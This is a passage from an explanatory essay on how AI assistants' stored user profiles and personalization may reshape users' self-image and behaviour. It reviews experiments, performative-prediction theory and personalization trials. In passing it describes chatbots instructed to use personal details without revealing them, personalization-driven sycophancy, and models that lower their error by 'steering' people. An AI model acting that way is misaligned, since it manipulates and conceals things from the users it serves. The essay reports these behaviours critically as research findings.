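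In these comparisons, the human assessor could be the one changing people's behaviour. Another study therefore included a group who described themselves without being assessed. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Both assessed groups therefore presented themselves as more analytical than the unassessed group did, and the AI group did so more. If an employer had hired everyone who scored at least 6, about 27 per cent of the participants would have got the job under an AI assessor but not under a human one.

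Those figures come from people's descriptions of how they would approach a task. In a later study of 1,789 people, the answers determined who could join a paid research pool. Participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, and the AI group again ranked the analytical ones higher. The effect was small (a correlation of about 0.11), but it is probably a better guide to real applications than the larger effects found in imagined ones.

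Goergen and colleagues traced the effect to a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. When the researchers asked people to write down why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, the difference between the AI and human groups disappeared. When asked why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as less analytical than they did for a human. Telling applicants that an AI would screen them but a person would make the final decision weakened the effect but did not remove it.

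The participants were responding to their own beliefs about the AI, not to its model of them. Nearly everyone who shares those beliefs would shift in the same direction, whatever the system had stored about them. The results still show how easily people adjust to what they imagine a judge wants. Someone who thinks her assistant prefers orderly people may write to it in an orderly way, and it will then record her as orderly.

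### Whether the performance becomes a belief

The studies described in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) show what people say about themselves while they expect a judgement, and the paper leaves the long-term consequences to future research. Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, says there that "we become what we believe AI wants to see," which goes further than the studies do.

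Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the late 1960s and early 1970s, predicts that some performances will turn into beliefs. It holds that people partly infer their own attitudes and traits from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, much as an outsider would. They rely on this more when their inner sense of them is weak or unclear.

Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, then were paid either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid 1 dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid 20 dollars did. Festinger thought they had changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having lied. Bem's explanation doesn't require discomfort. Students paid 1 dollar couldn't explain their praise by the money, as those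 paid 20 dollars could, so they inferred that they must have quite liked the tasks.

Job applicants are like the student with 20 dollars. They want the job and know that they are tailoring their answers, so according to the theory they have little reason to conclude that they are analytical people. The study with the no-assessment group supports this. Participants described themselves again at least four days after the first round, some of them for a different kind of assessor. Those who switched from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical than they had the first time. That looks like a performance that people drop when the audience changes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody switched from an AI assessor to no assessor, and only that switch would show whether any of the performance persisted in private.

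Ruth's case is closer to the student with 1 dollar. No one is paying or judging her when she sends a memo instead of giving a talk. The assistant's draft made the memo easier, but that influence is easy to overlook, so she may attribute the choice to her own character. Self-perception theory therefore predicts a stronger effect from months of convenience she barely notices than from a high-stakes assessment. It also predicts a weaker effect if she realises that she would have given the talk if the assistant had drafted one.

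An audience can make people more likely to take on a trait they perform, though, and Petro summarises research on this effect. In a 1994 study by Barry Schlenker and colleagues, people prepared to present themselves in a particular way in an interview, and their view of themselves changed only if they expected the interview to happen. Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock found in 2008 that people took on a trait they had displayed in a public blog. In 2011, Joseph Walther and colleagues added feedback and found that people adopted the trait more when a reply confirmed it, even if a computer had produced the reply.

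That last finding raises a concern about assistants that remember users, because they routinely confirm what users say about themselves. If Ruth calls herself hopeless at presenting, partly to get gentler help, and the assistant replies that many people find presenting hard, she has both displayed the trait and received confirmation of it. But the participants in these studies displayed a trait at a researcher's request and reported on themselves soon afterwards, so the results don't show whether the change lasts through a week of ordinary life.

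Some habits that people adopt for an AI persist. In a 2024 experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool, summarised in *Study Finds AI Training Causes Persistent Behavioral Changes in Human Decision-Making*, people who knew that their choices would train an AI behaved differently from those who didn't, and continued to do so after the training ended. The researchers concluded that the new routine had become habitual. This supports the idea that performing for a machine can have a lasting effect on behaviour, but not the idea that people come to see themselves as the person they acted as, because a habit can exist without any change in self-image.

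### Correcting, distrusting and deferring

To test how far people will go along with a machine that is plainly wrong about them, Wang and colleagues told students that an AI called SAMI would read their self-introductions, infer their personalities and match them with teammates. The researchers actually wrote SAMI's inferences themselves, using a standard personality questionnaire they had given the students at least a week earlier. Half of the 20 students they interviewed received about ten statements that agreed with their answers. The other half received statements based on reversed answers, so a careful person might read that she could be careless.

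Only two of the ten students with reversed descriptions called them completely inaccurate. The rest rated them 2 or 3 out of 5, and many searched their daily lives for evidence that SAMI was right. One student had rated her description as very inaccurate but was greatly relieved to learn that it was fake. She had worried that SAMI had noticed how other people saw her, because "AI is a lot smarter than me."

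Wang and colleagues attribute some of this to the Barnum effect, and the statements were general enough that most people could think of an occasion that fitted. But the researchers had deliberately contradicted what each student had said, and about 40 per cent of the statements were negative rather than flattering. The authority students gave the AI also seems to have mattered. One man who considered himself an expert in technology said that if a person had told him such things, he would have thought they were wrong, but that an AI might have found a pattern he couldn't see.

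Other students spotted the errors and excused them. Some blamed the input. One student, who thought of himself as meticulous, read that he could be careless and reasoned that he hadn't mentioned being meticulous in his introduction. More than half of those with reversed descriptions were forgiving, and described SAMI as well-meaning but not very capable. This may be the least helpful reaction when a system has a memory, because a user who excuses a mistake without correcting it leaves it in her profile, even if her view of herself hasn't changed.

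Students were less forgiving in the larger survey of 198. The 141 who received reversed descriptions lost more trust in SAMI than the 57 who received accurate ones, and also came to think it less intelligent, less likeable and less humanlike. Students who knew more about AI lost more trust. Neither study measured whether the descriptions changed how students saw themselves, and a student who rated a false description 3 out of 5 may still have seen herself as she did before.

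Whether an error pleases people also affects how they respond to it. In a 2018 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, which Petro describes, people looked at the interests an advertising system had inferred about them. Many tried to explain the wrong ones rather than conclude that the algorithm had failed, and they were content with a mistaken inference if it described someone they would be proud to be. People can also resent not getting a flattering label. Morgan, in *Behind the label*, recalls that users of the Chinese app WeChat complained in 2015 of the humiliation of having their data mined and then not being shown a BMW advert.

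People object more readily when a machine speaks for them. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined AI tools for cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which a person restates a distressing thought in a more helpful way. The AI rewrote participants' thoughts in the first person, as if they had written the new version themselves. Some felt misrepresented when it replaced their feelings with cheerfulness, and one accused it of "twisting my words". Many treated the text as outside advice, like that of a friend, a stranger or a psychologist, rather than as their own voice. One participant saw the AI as a stranger and gave its praise little weight.

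The participants in that study could compare the AI's version with their original thought and see what had changed. The students with SAMI had no original to check against, and neither did the people wearing sensors, whose device supposedly measured something they couldn't feel. People seem likely to defer when they think a system has better evidence than they do, and to object when they can check its claims against something they know well. If so, Ruth would quickly correct an assistant that got her job title wrong, but she might hesitate over "socially anxious", especially if it told her it had noticed a pattern across six months of conversations.

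Letting people edit a machine's description of them won't always lead them to correct it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people felt unqualified to change their own personality profile because they saw the algorithm that wrote it as the expert, even though they were better placed to judge whether it was right.

### Profiles that nobody sees

The adverts changed how people saw themselves only when those people believed that someone had inferred something about them from their behaviour. So "socially anxious" can affect Ruth as a label she recognises only if she knows or suspects that it is in her profile.

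This applies to most targeted adverts as well. Advertisers mark many of them with a small blue triangle, but Oetting cites a 2015 report that fewer than one in ten people knew what it meant. Another survey found that 37 per cent were aware of it. The researchers write in The Conversation that the triangle, which the industry introduced partly to reassure people, may be what makes these adverts affect how people see themselves. An assistant that says "based on what I know about you" before each suggestion could have the same effect.

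Users can also guess at a system's model of them from what it shows them. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, interviewed 24 people about how TikTok's personalized feed informed their understanding of their own identities. Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal (2025), in *Algorithmic Self-Diagnosis from Targeted Ads*, discuss a more troubling version, in which someone keeps seeing adverts for depression treatment and begins to wonder whether she is depressed. She treats the advert as a symptom and looks for an explanation. The advertiser may know nothing about her mood and may be advertising to everyone in her city, in which case she is responding to a profile that doesn't exist, as people did in the 2016 experiments.

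A hidden profile can still influence Ruth through what the assistant selects and how it treats her, much as the false photographs influenced the women in the headphone experiment. If her view of herself changes this way, she will have no description from the machine to dispute, and may take her new opinion for self-knowledge.

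## How a user's changed behaviour confirms the profile

If Ruth does come to think of herself as a nervous speaker, the entry "socially anxious" can be right by October even if it was wrong in March and nobody has changed it since. Simple arithmetic shows how, and why we can infer little from the final match about what happened in between.

### A model with two equations

Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how anxious Ruth is about speaking, and let m be the assistant's estimate of it. After each round of conversations, both change:

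- x′ = x + a(m − x)
- m′ = m + b(x − m)

In the first line Ruth moves a fraction a of the way towards the profile, and in the second the profile moves a fraction b of the way towards Ruth. This is only an illustration. The numbers below are invented, and nobody seems to have measured a or b for a real assistant.

Suppose Ruth starts at 0.2, fairly relaxed, and the profile starts at 0.8. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, the first round takes Ruth up to 0.23 and the profile down to 0.68. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter each round. The quantity b·x + a·m stays the same throughout, because whatever Ruth's move adds to it the profile's move takes away. That fixes where they meet:

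- (b·x₀ + a·m₀) / (a + b)

Here x₀ and m₀ are the starting values, and the answer is 0.32. Other values of a and b give other endings:

| Case | a | b | Ruth and the profile settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the assistant does affects Ruth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Ruth drifts and the profile learns quickly | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Ruth drifts and the profile learns slowly | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ruth resists and the profile learns quickly | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

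In every row, the final profile describes Ruth perfectly. An engineer who tested its predictions at the end would get the same excellent score whether the profile had tracked her, moved her most of the way towards its mistaken description of her, or annoyed her so much that she stopped being nervous altogether.

Ruth eventually covers a/(a + b) of the original gap, which is a fifth with the quick profile and 71 per cent with the slow one. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so an influence too weak to notice in any one week can still move her a long way if the profile corrects itself even more slowly. Real profiles may well be slow in this sense. In their pilot, Sun and colleagues had models retain old entries because, they explain, the memory systems companies use are also biased towards keeping them.

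A poor fit doesn't rule out influence either. If Ruth moves away from the profile faster than it adjusts to her, say with a = −0.25 and b = 0.2, the gap widens until she reaches the bottom of the scale. Meanwhile, the profile looks less and less accurate, although it is affecting her more than in any row of the table.

To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to vary the starting profile. If two people both begin at 0.2, and one is given a slow profile that starts at 0.8 while the other is given a slow profile that starts at 0.2, they finish at 0.63 and 0.20. The difference comes entirely from the profiles. This is the randomised comparison proposed at the start, and accuracy data from only one of the two people could not replace it, however much was collected.

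### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their central concept is the distribution map, which links a predictive model's settings, θ, to D(θ), the pattern of data that a population produces once somebody uses the model with those settings. The data therefore depend on which model is in use, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that they don't.

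A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it gives rise to. Writing ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error, or loss, on a data point z, the stable settings θ* satisfy:

- θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ*)

A company that retrained a stable model on fresh data would get the same model back.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to invitations to speak. Suppose that users who sound nervous would decline 70 per cent of invitations if the assistant expected either answer equally, and other users would decline 30 per cent. Suppose also that every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50 per cent moves the real rate 2 points in the same direction. If the model predicts 70 per cent for the nervous users, they will decline 74 per cent. The company retrains it to predict 74, and the rate rises to 74.8. With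 further retraining, the prediction and the real rate both settle at 75 per cent, which makes the model exactly right.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always settles on a single stable model under three conditions. One limits how much people react. D is "ε-sensitive" if

- W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil. So ε caps how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two conditions concern the loss. Its slope must not change too abruptly when the data or the settings change (a limit called β), and it must curve upwards by at least a certain amount (γ), so that one best model stands out clearly. Retraining then converges if

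- ε < γ/β

In words, people's reactions must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, builds on this theorem and repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. For example, if everybody accepts an invitation whenever the model predicts a refusal, and refuses whenever it predicts acceptance, retraining alternates between the two predictions for ever.

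#### Why a stable model need not be a good one

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available. In the example, a model that predicted 83 per cent for nervous users and 17 per cent for the others would push the real rates to about 77 and 23. Its predictions would be off by more than 6 points, but its average squared error would be slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because people who nearly always do the same thing are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call reducing error by changing people "steering", and distinguish it from "learning", which means fitting people as they currently are. Whether a company's training would reward steering depends on its objective. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under conditions much like those above, stable models are close to the most accurate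 ones, but this result is about error and doesn't show whether the people are better off.

A medical prediction model can be accurate and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, as the model predicted, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before.

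They then worked through the simplest version of this problem, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. The model's ability to rank patients by risk improved in four of the eight possible situations, but in two of those it had done harm. Its ranking got worse in the other four, but in two of those it had done good. This can happen because the warning about high-risk patients turns out to be wrong when a doctor treats them successfully. Similarly, if an assistant used "socially anxious" as a reason to help Ruth rehearse, and the help worked, the entry would become less accurate. A company that judged profiles by accuracy would count that as a failure.

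Performative prediction should be applied to one person with care. Dean and colleagues point out that the theory describes populations, so D(θ) may hardly change when individuals change in opposite directions. The theory also describes a company retraining a model, but Li and colleagues argue in their paper on social media that memory and adaptation within a conversation could strengthen the feedback loop without any change to the model's weights.

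### Learning only from what the system showed

The two equations assume that the profile learns from x, Ruth's actual trait, but the assistant sees only what she does with its suggestions. Banks have the same difficulty, because they find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines it with the theory above.

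The starkest example is in intensive care, where doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a bad outcome. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks correct. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, look beyond the moral problem to how such cases affect medical knowledge. Some of these patients would have died anyway, and the prediction changed only how they died, while others might have lived. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, calls the prediction operative in the first case and transformative in the second, but the hospital's records look the same for both. Ruth's refusals are similar, though much less serious. She may have been going to decline the conference anyway, in which case the assistant only saved her ten minutes of typing.

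Selection can also hide improvements. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies an artificial-lung treatment to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the treatment improves, these patients might benefit from it, but nobody would find out because none of them receives it. Likewise, Ruth may become a better speaker by running workshops she never mentions, and an assistant that suggests only memos will not detect the improvement.

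The illustration can take this into account. Suppose the behaviour that the assistant observes lies a share s of the way from Ruth's real trait to the profile, because its own drafts and suggestions helped to produce that behaviour. It observes x + s(m − x) instead of x, and the second equation becomes:

- m′ = m + b(1 − s)(x − m)

With s = 0.9, a quick profile (b = 0.2) corrects itself no faster than the slow one did, and Ruth ends at 0.63 instead of 0.32. The profile also looks accurate from the first day, because the assistant sees an error of 0.06 when the real error is 0.6. With s = 1, the profile never changes, and Ruth drifts all the way to 0.8.

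Several kinds of behaviour could make s large. One is saving effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who know what they want but have to spend time explaining it to an AI. Those with common tastes accept the default, those with very unusual tastes do the work themselves, and the people in between get the results furthest from what they wanted. Nobody's preferences change, but if the AI then learns from the results, its defaults become even narrower. Another is reporting preferences that are closer to the system's predictions. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes randomised laboratory experiments in which showing people a personalised prediction of their rating biased the rating they then gave. Graphical displays caused less bias than numbers, but no design removed it.

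Testing doesn't solve the problem if the test data come from the same loop. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. Recommendations made the users behave more alike without making them better off, and the users who gained least had conformed most. They also warn that a test on past behaviour favours systems similar to the one that shaped that behaviour. If a company used Ruth's chat history to compare two ways of profiling her, it would therefore tend to prefer the one whose results were closer to her existing profile.

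#### When an accurate system keeps pushing

In the two-equation model, a profile stops affecting Ruth once it is right. Recommender systems, which choose what films or articles to show people, may be more harmful. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulated a user with a level of interest in each of 100 items. The system showed her five items at a time. Clicking on an item shifted her interest in it slightly, and ignoring it shifted her interest the other way. They called the process degenerate if her interests could move arbitrarily far from where they began.

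One simulation compared how five recommenders changed a user's interests over 5,000 rounds. Her interests changed most slowly when the system chose items at random. They changed faster under two standard algorithms that learned from her clicks, and faster still under an "oracle", even though it always knew her current interests exactly. They changed fastest under a system that picked the items that could shift them most. All but the random system soon narrowed what they showed to about five items.

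This follows largely from the assumption that interest reinforces itself. In a simpler version of the model, where interest tends to return to a natural level, interest settles down regardless of what the system shows. Evidence from real services is also mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of film recommendations in which people's choices narrowed over time, several studies of online news that found evidence against the effect, and a Facebook study in which researchers concluded that users' own choices were more responsible than the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues think a recommender can speed up or slow down a tendency the user already has. They found that the best ways to slow it were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones.

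### An experiment on narrowed learning

A person who sees only a selection may not realise how much is missing. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner tested this in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, using a subject nobody could already know, how to classify crystal-like aliens. They recruited 343 people online and analysed data from 200, according to Dolan (2025) in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*. The aliens belonged to eight categories and had six features, such as brightness and curvature, each hidden behind a grey box that participants could click to open.

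For participants in the personalised groups, the system kept a simple user model, the estimated chance that the person would open each kind of box. Each estimate started at one half and became (1 + times opened)/(2 + trials so far), so someone who had checked brightness in six of the first eight trials had an estimate of 0.7 for brightness. From 32 possible aliens, the algorithm picked the 12 with the highest expected number of opened boxes and showed one of those. A control group saw all the categories equally often and had to open every box. Another group chose what to study.

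The personalised groups saw a narrower range of aliens over the 128 learning trials and tended to look at fewer features. When they later classified new aliens, their mistakes showed a more distorted picture of the categories than the control group's. People who chose for themselves did about as well as the control group, which suggests that the distortion came from the algorithm and not simply from the freedom to skip things. Participants in the personalised groups were often confident when they were wrong, even about categories they had rarely or never seen.

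The evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests. The researchers used three ways of arranging the categories, and one was so hard that the control group failed at it too. In the other two, the evidence was stronger for the pattern of mistakes than for accuracy. A separate test, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together, was inconclusive. The experiment also didn't vary the profile's description of a person while keeping everything else fixed, so it doesn't show that people came to resemble a description. It does show that a system which follows someone's habits can leave them with a poor understanding of a subject without their realising it.

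That is still relevant to Ruth, because a user who doesn't know what she is missing has no reason to correct her profile. After a year of memos, she may be quite sure that she would hate a panel discussion, though she has never been on one. Knowing that the system selects what she sees might help. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng gave 200 people identical reviews, described either as general summaries or as content filtered to the reader's preferences. Those who thought the reviews were filtered were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what the system had left out. The two studies' tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results are compatible if overconfidence depends on not noticing the filter.

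### What the equations leave out

The largest omission is everyone else in Ruth's life. Suppose her colleagues and her own temperament pull her back towards 0.2, by just 1 per cent of the distance each round, while the slow profile keeps influencing her. In the long run she and the profile both return to 0.2, because that is now the only value at which neither changes. But her anxiety first climbs to about 0.55 over 44 rounds, then takes about 280 more to fall halfway back. If a round is a week, the climb takes ten months and the fall halfway back takes more than five years, and the profile looks fairly accurate for nearly all of that time. Even a mistake that eventually corrects itself could last for most of someone's early career.

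The equations also cover only one trait at a time. Ruth's profile describes her as socially anxious and "not really a presentations person", and each entry makes the other look better supported, so deleting one may not be enough to stop the memos. Traits can also conflict. An entry such as "ambitious" might lead the assistant to recommend the conference after all, depending on which entries its software happened to retrieve that day.

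Finally, x and m share a scale whose meaning never changes, whereas in Hacking's looping effect the meaning of a label can change as people respond to it. Ruth may accept that she is socially anxious and decide this means she prepares more thoroughly than other people and so should speak more often. Her score would stay the same, but the assistant's advice to send a poster would now be wrong.

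## What trials and usage records of AI assistants have found

In the two-equation illustration, Ruth moved a fraction a of the way towards her profile in each round, but a was an invented number. To estimate it for real people, researchers would have to compare what users were like before and after talking to an assistant with what the assistant had stored about them. Researchers have come close by varying whether a chatbot personalizes its answers, measuring how people change after talking to a chatbot that knows nothing about them, and examining what people already do with Claude.

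### Trials that vary personalization

In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as what makes a relationship healthy, a time when someone had hurt them, or a difficult conversation they needed to have. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's had the person's answers to an intake questionnaire.

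The questionnaire asked about personality, values, politics, work, health and recent life events. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into plain sentences. A high score for neuroticism, for example, became "often worries or feels stressed". The chatbot had instructions to use these details without revealing that it had them, but participants still rated both personalized chatbots as much more tailored to them than the control (by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations).

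The table compares each personalized group with the group whose chatbot remembered nothing.

| Outcome | Memory of earlier chats | Intake questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (1 to 7) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Confidence in one's own abilities (1 to 5) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice (1 to 7) | 0.34 lower after day one | 0.39 lower after day one, then partly catching up |
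| Personal disclosures, counted in messages | Rose faster | No reliable difference |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice (1 to 7) | No reliable difference | 0.30 higher |

Confidence in one's own abilities is the closest of these to self-concept. Participants rated statements such as "I can usually solve even challenging and complex tasks well." The estimated effect was −0.09 standard deviations for memory and zero for the questionnaire. The reported standard errors imply a margin of about 0.14 either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. But the trial could have missed an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is the size of the effect that teachers' expectations have on pupils' results.

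A larger effect could also have cancelled out in the average, for instance if profiles made the worriers in the questionnaire group less confident and the calm people more confident. Akbulut and colleagues asked about traits and values only at intake, so they did not measure whether people became more like their profiles. They could still partially test this by checking whether people with worried profiles lost confidence compared with equally worried people in the control group. They don't report this comparison, and they told participants they would delete the data after finishing their analyses.

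Even a second questionnaire on day five might have found little, because the profiles based on the first one only repeated what people had said about themselves. In the terms of the illustration, x and m started at the same value, so there was no gap to close. Such a profile could still keep people as they are. It could also exaggerate a trait, because Gemini was told to leave out the numbers, and without them a moderate worrier may sound much like an extreme one. The chatbots were also told not to speculate beyond what people had told them, so the trial excluded entries like "socially anxious", which Ruth's assistant inferred from two remarks.

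#### Advice, disclosure and other people

After the first day, people were less willing to act on advice from either personalized chatbot than from the control. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have seemed presumptuous by appearing to know people so soon. But the memory chatbot had no memories on the first day. As they acknowledge in a footnote, both personalized chatbots had different instructions from the control, and these may explain the difference. For example, the instructions said that very few responses should be generic, which is an odd requirement for a chatbot that has no information about the user yet. The published instructions also told the personalized chatbots, but not the control, to match the user's tone.

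Jain and colleagues similarly suspected that the instruction to personalize affected sycophancy more than the information about the user did. Switching personalization on usually changes both, which makes it hard for anyone testing user models to separate their effects. The fitted trend suggests that the questionnaire group had closed about half of its gap with the control group by the fifth day.

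All three groups described their conversations as equally deep. But when a model counted the personal statements in their messages, the number rose faster in the memory group, which shared more opinions and experiences in particular. The difference between the overall averages, 3.34 and 3.04, just missed statistical significance, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If the result holds up, a chatbot that remembers people will learn about them faster, and they may not notice that they are telling it more.

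People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for personal advice. People in the questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with stored facts about someone feels like a machine, so it doesn't replace a friend, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more human. That doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

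At the end of the trial, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Personalization didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible ones. The memory group accepted more of the sensible ones, by about half a suggestion on average, so they may have been slightly more open to the AI's ideas without being more gullible.

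#### Changes that came with repeated use

Many of the changes over the five days occurred regardless of personalization. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. They also became more accepting of people who turn to chatbots for care, friendship or advice.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused these changes. Answering the same questions five days in a row may have contributed. But the changes also occurred in the control group, where the chatbot had no profile of the user, so they don't require one. A company that surveyed its users before and after introducing a memory feature could easily credit the feature with changes that would have happened anyway.

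Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues also varied personalization, in a 2025 trial that Akbulut and colleagues summarise. They mainly tested how people respond to chatbots that try more or less hard to form a relationship with them. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made no difference to how appealing people found it or to their social and emotional health, but it made them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think of AI as conscious. None of the outcomes in that summary concerns whether people came to resemble what the chatbot remembered about them.

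### Changes that need no profile

Researchers have found changes in people's self-concept and values after single conversations with chatbots that had no stored information about them. These findings give an idea of how much a short conversation can do. User models can't have caused the changes, so a trial of user models would have to rule out the effects of conversation alone.

#### Self-ratings that move towards the chatbot's

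In their experiment on personality, Li and colleagues had 92 people in the United States talk to GPT-4o for an average of nine minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Before and after, participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits 100 times, and the researchers averaged the results. They then calculated the distance between each person and the chatbot:

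- distance = |s₁ − c₁| + |s₂ − c₂| + … + |s₂₀ − c₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating of a trait, c is the chatbot's, and each trait can add at most 1. After personal conversations, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. The average gap per trait, across 20 traits, therefore shrank from about 21 percentage points to 19. After impersonal conversations, the gap per trait shrank by less than one point, which could be due to chance. People who had discussed personal topics also became slightly more like one another, and 72 per cent of them noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

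GPT-4o rated itself below 20 per cent on eight negative traits, including selfish, cranky and jealous. Participants' average self-ratings fell on all eight after they chatted with it, by about 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that participants took on the chatbot's traits, but people may simply have rated themselves more kindly after a pleasant chat. Anyone who felt better about themselves would have lowered these ratings, and so moved towards GPT-4o's, whatever the chatbot's personality.

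The two explanations make different predictions for four positive traits (generous, organized, affectionate and loyal) on which the average participant started clearly above the chatbot. These ratings should have fallen if participants were taking on the chatbot's traits, but risen if they were being kinder to themselves. Two rose and two fell, none by more than about 2 points. This is a crude test because the averages combine both groups of participants, but it doesn't favour either explanation.

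Comparing the two kinds of topic doesn't settle the question either. The personal topics invited people to talk about an accomplishment they were proud of or what they were most grateful for, and writing about those in a diary might also make someone feel less cranky. Li and colleagues found that people who moved closer to the chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, which they interpret as a benefit of becoming alike. But enjoying the conversation may have led people to rate themselves more generously. A chatbot with a gloomy or disorganized personality would be a better test, because people would have to rate themselves less favourably to move towards it.

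#### Values that shift for one task

*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment with a stronger comparison group. In each of three rounds, 200 participants in the United States read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a third of a standard values questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city, which would mean leaving a place the person's partner liked.

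Only the second round involved AI. Fifty people read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations, and the other 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. The main measure was the weight people gave to achievement, power, independence and new experiences (personal focus) minus the weight they gave to security, tradition and caring for others (social focus).

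Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. They rated achievement and status as more important, while their concern for others hardly changed. In the third round, which took about six minutes and involved a new dilemma and no AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

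The readers saw much the same considerations, so the text alone can't explain the shift. The extra time might, since the people with chatbots spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second round and had to write at least five messages. The researchers say their design can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra reflection. They think the most likely cause is that commercial models lean towards Western, individualistic values, which would explain why all three had similar effects. But discussing a dilemma at length with anyone might have the same effect. People reused words and ideas from their own chatbot in their advice, although those who reused more did not shift more. A further group who discussed the dilemma with another person for the same length of time would help separate these explanations.

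People's values shifted in the same direction, but the researchers detected no convergence in which values people put first. This complicates the idea that a chatbot's character makes its users more alike. If everybody moves 0.4 points in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same. People become more alike only if they move towards the same point, as they seemed to in the personality experiment. So even if users have not become more alike, the assistant's character may still have affected them.

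A shift that fades in minutes can still matter, because people often consult an assistant when they have to decide something. If Ruth cares a little more about her own comfort for ten minutes and turns down the conference in that time, her refusal remains after the shift has passed. The assistant would then have new evidence about her, even though she had changed only briefly.

### What people do with Claude

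In experiments, researchers usually tell people what to talk about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had chosen to have, all from one week of December 2025. The work came partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It covered three ways a conversation might harm someone's control over their life, by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

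To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Claude models to rate and summarise the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of harm. The ratings mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but these could still include many that confused moderate with severe harm, so the rates are approximate.

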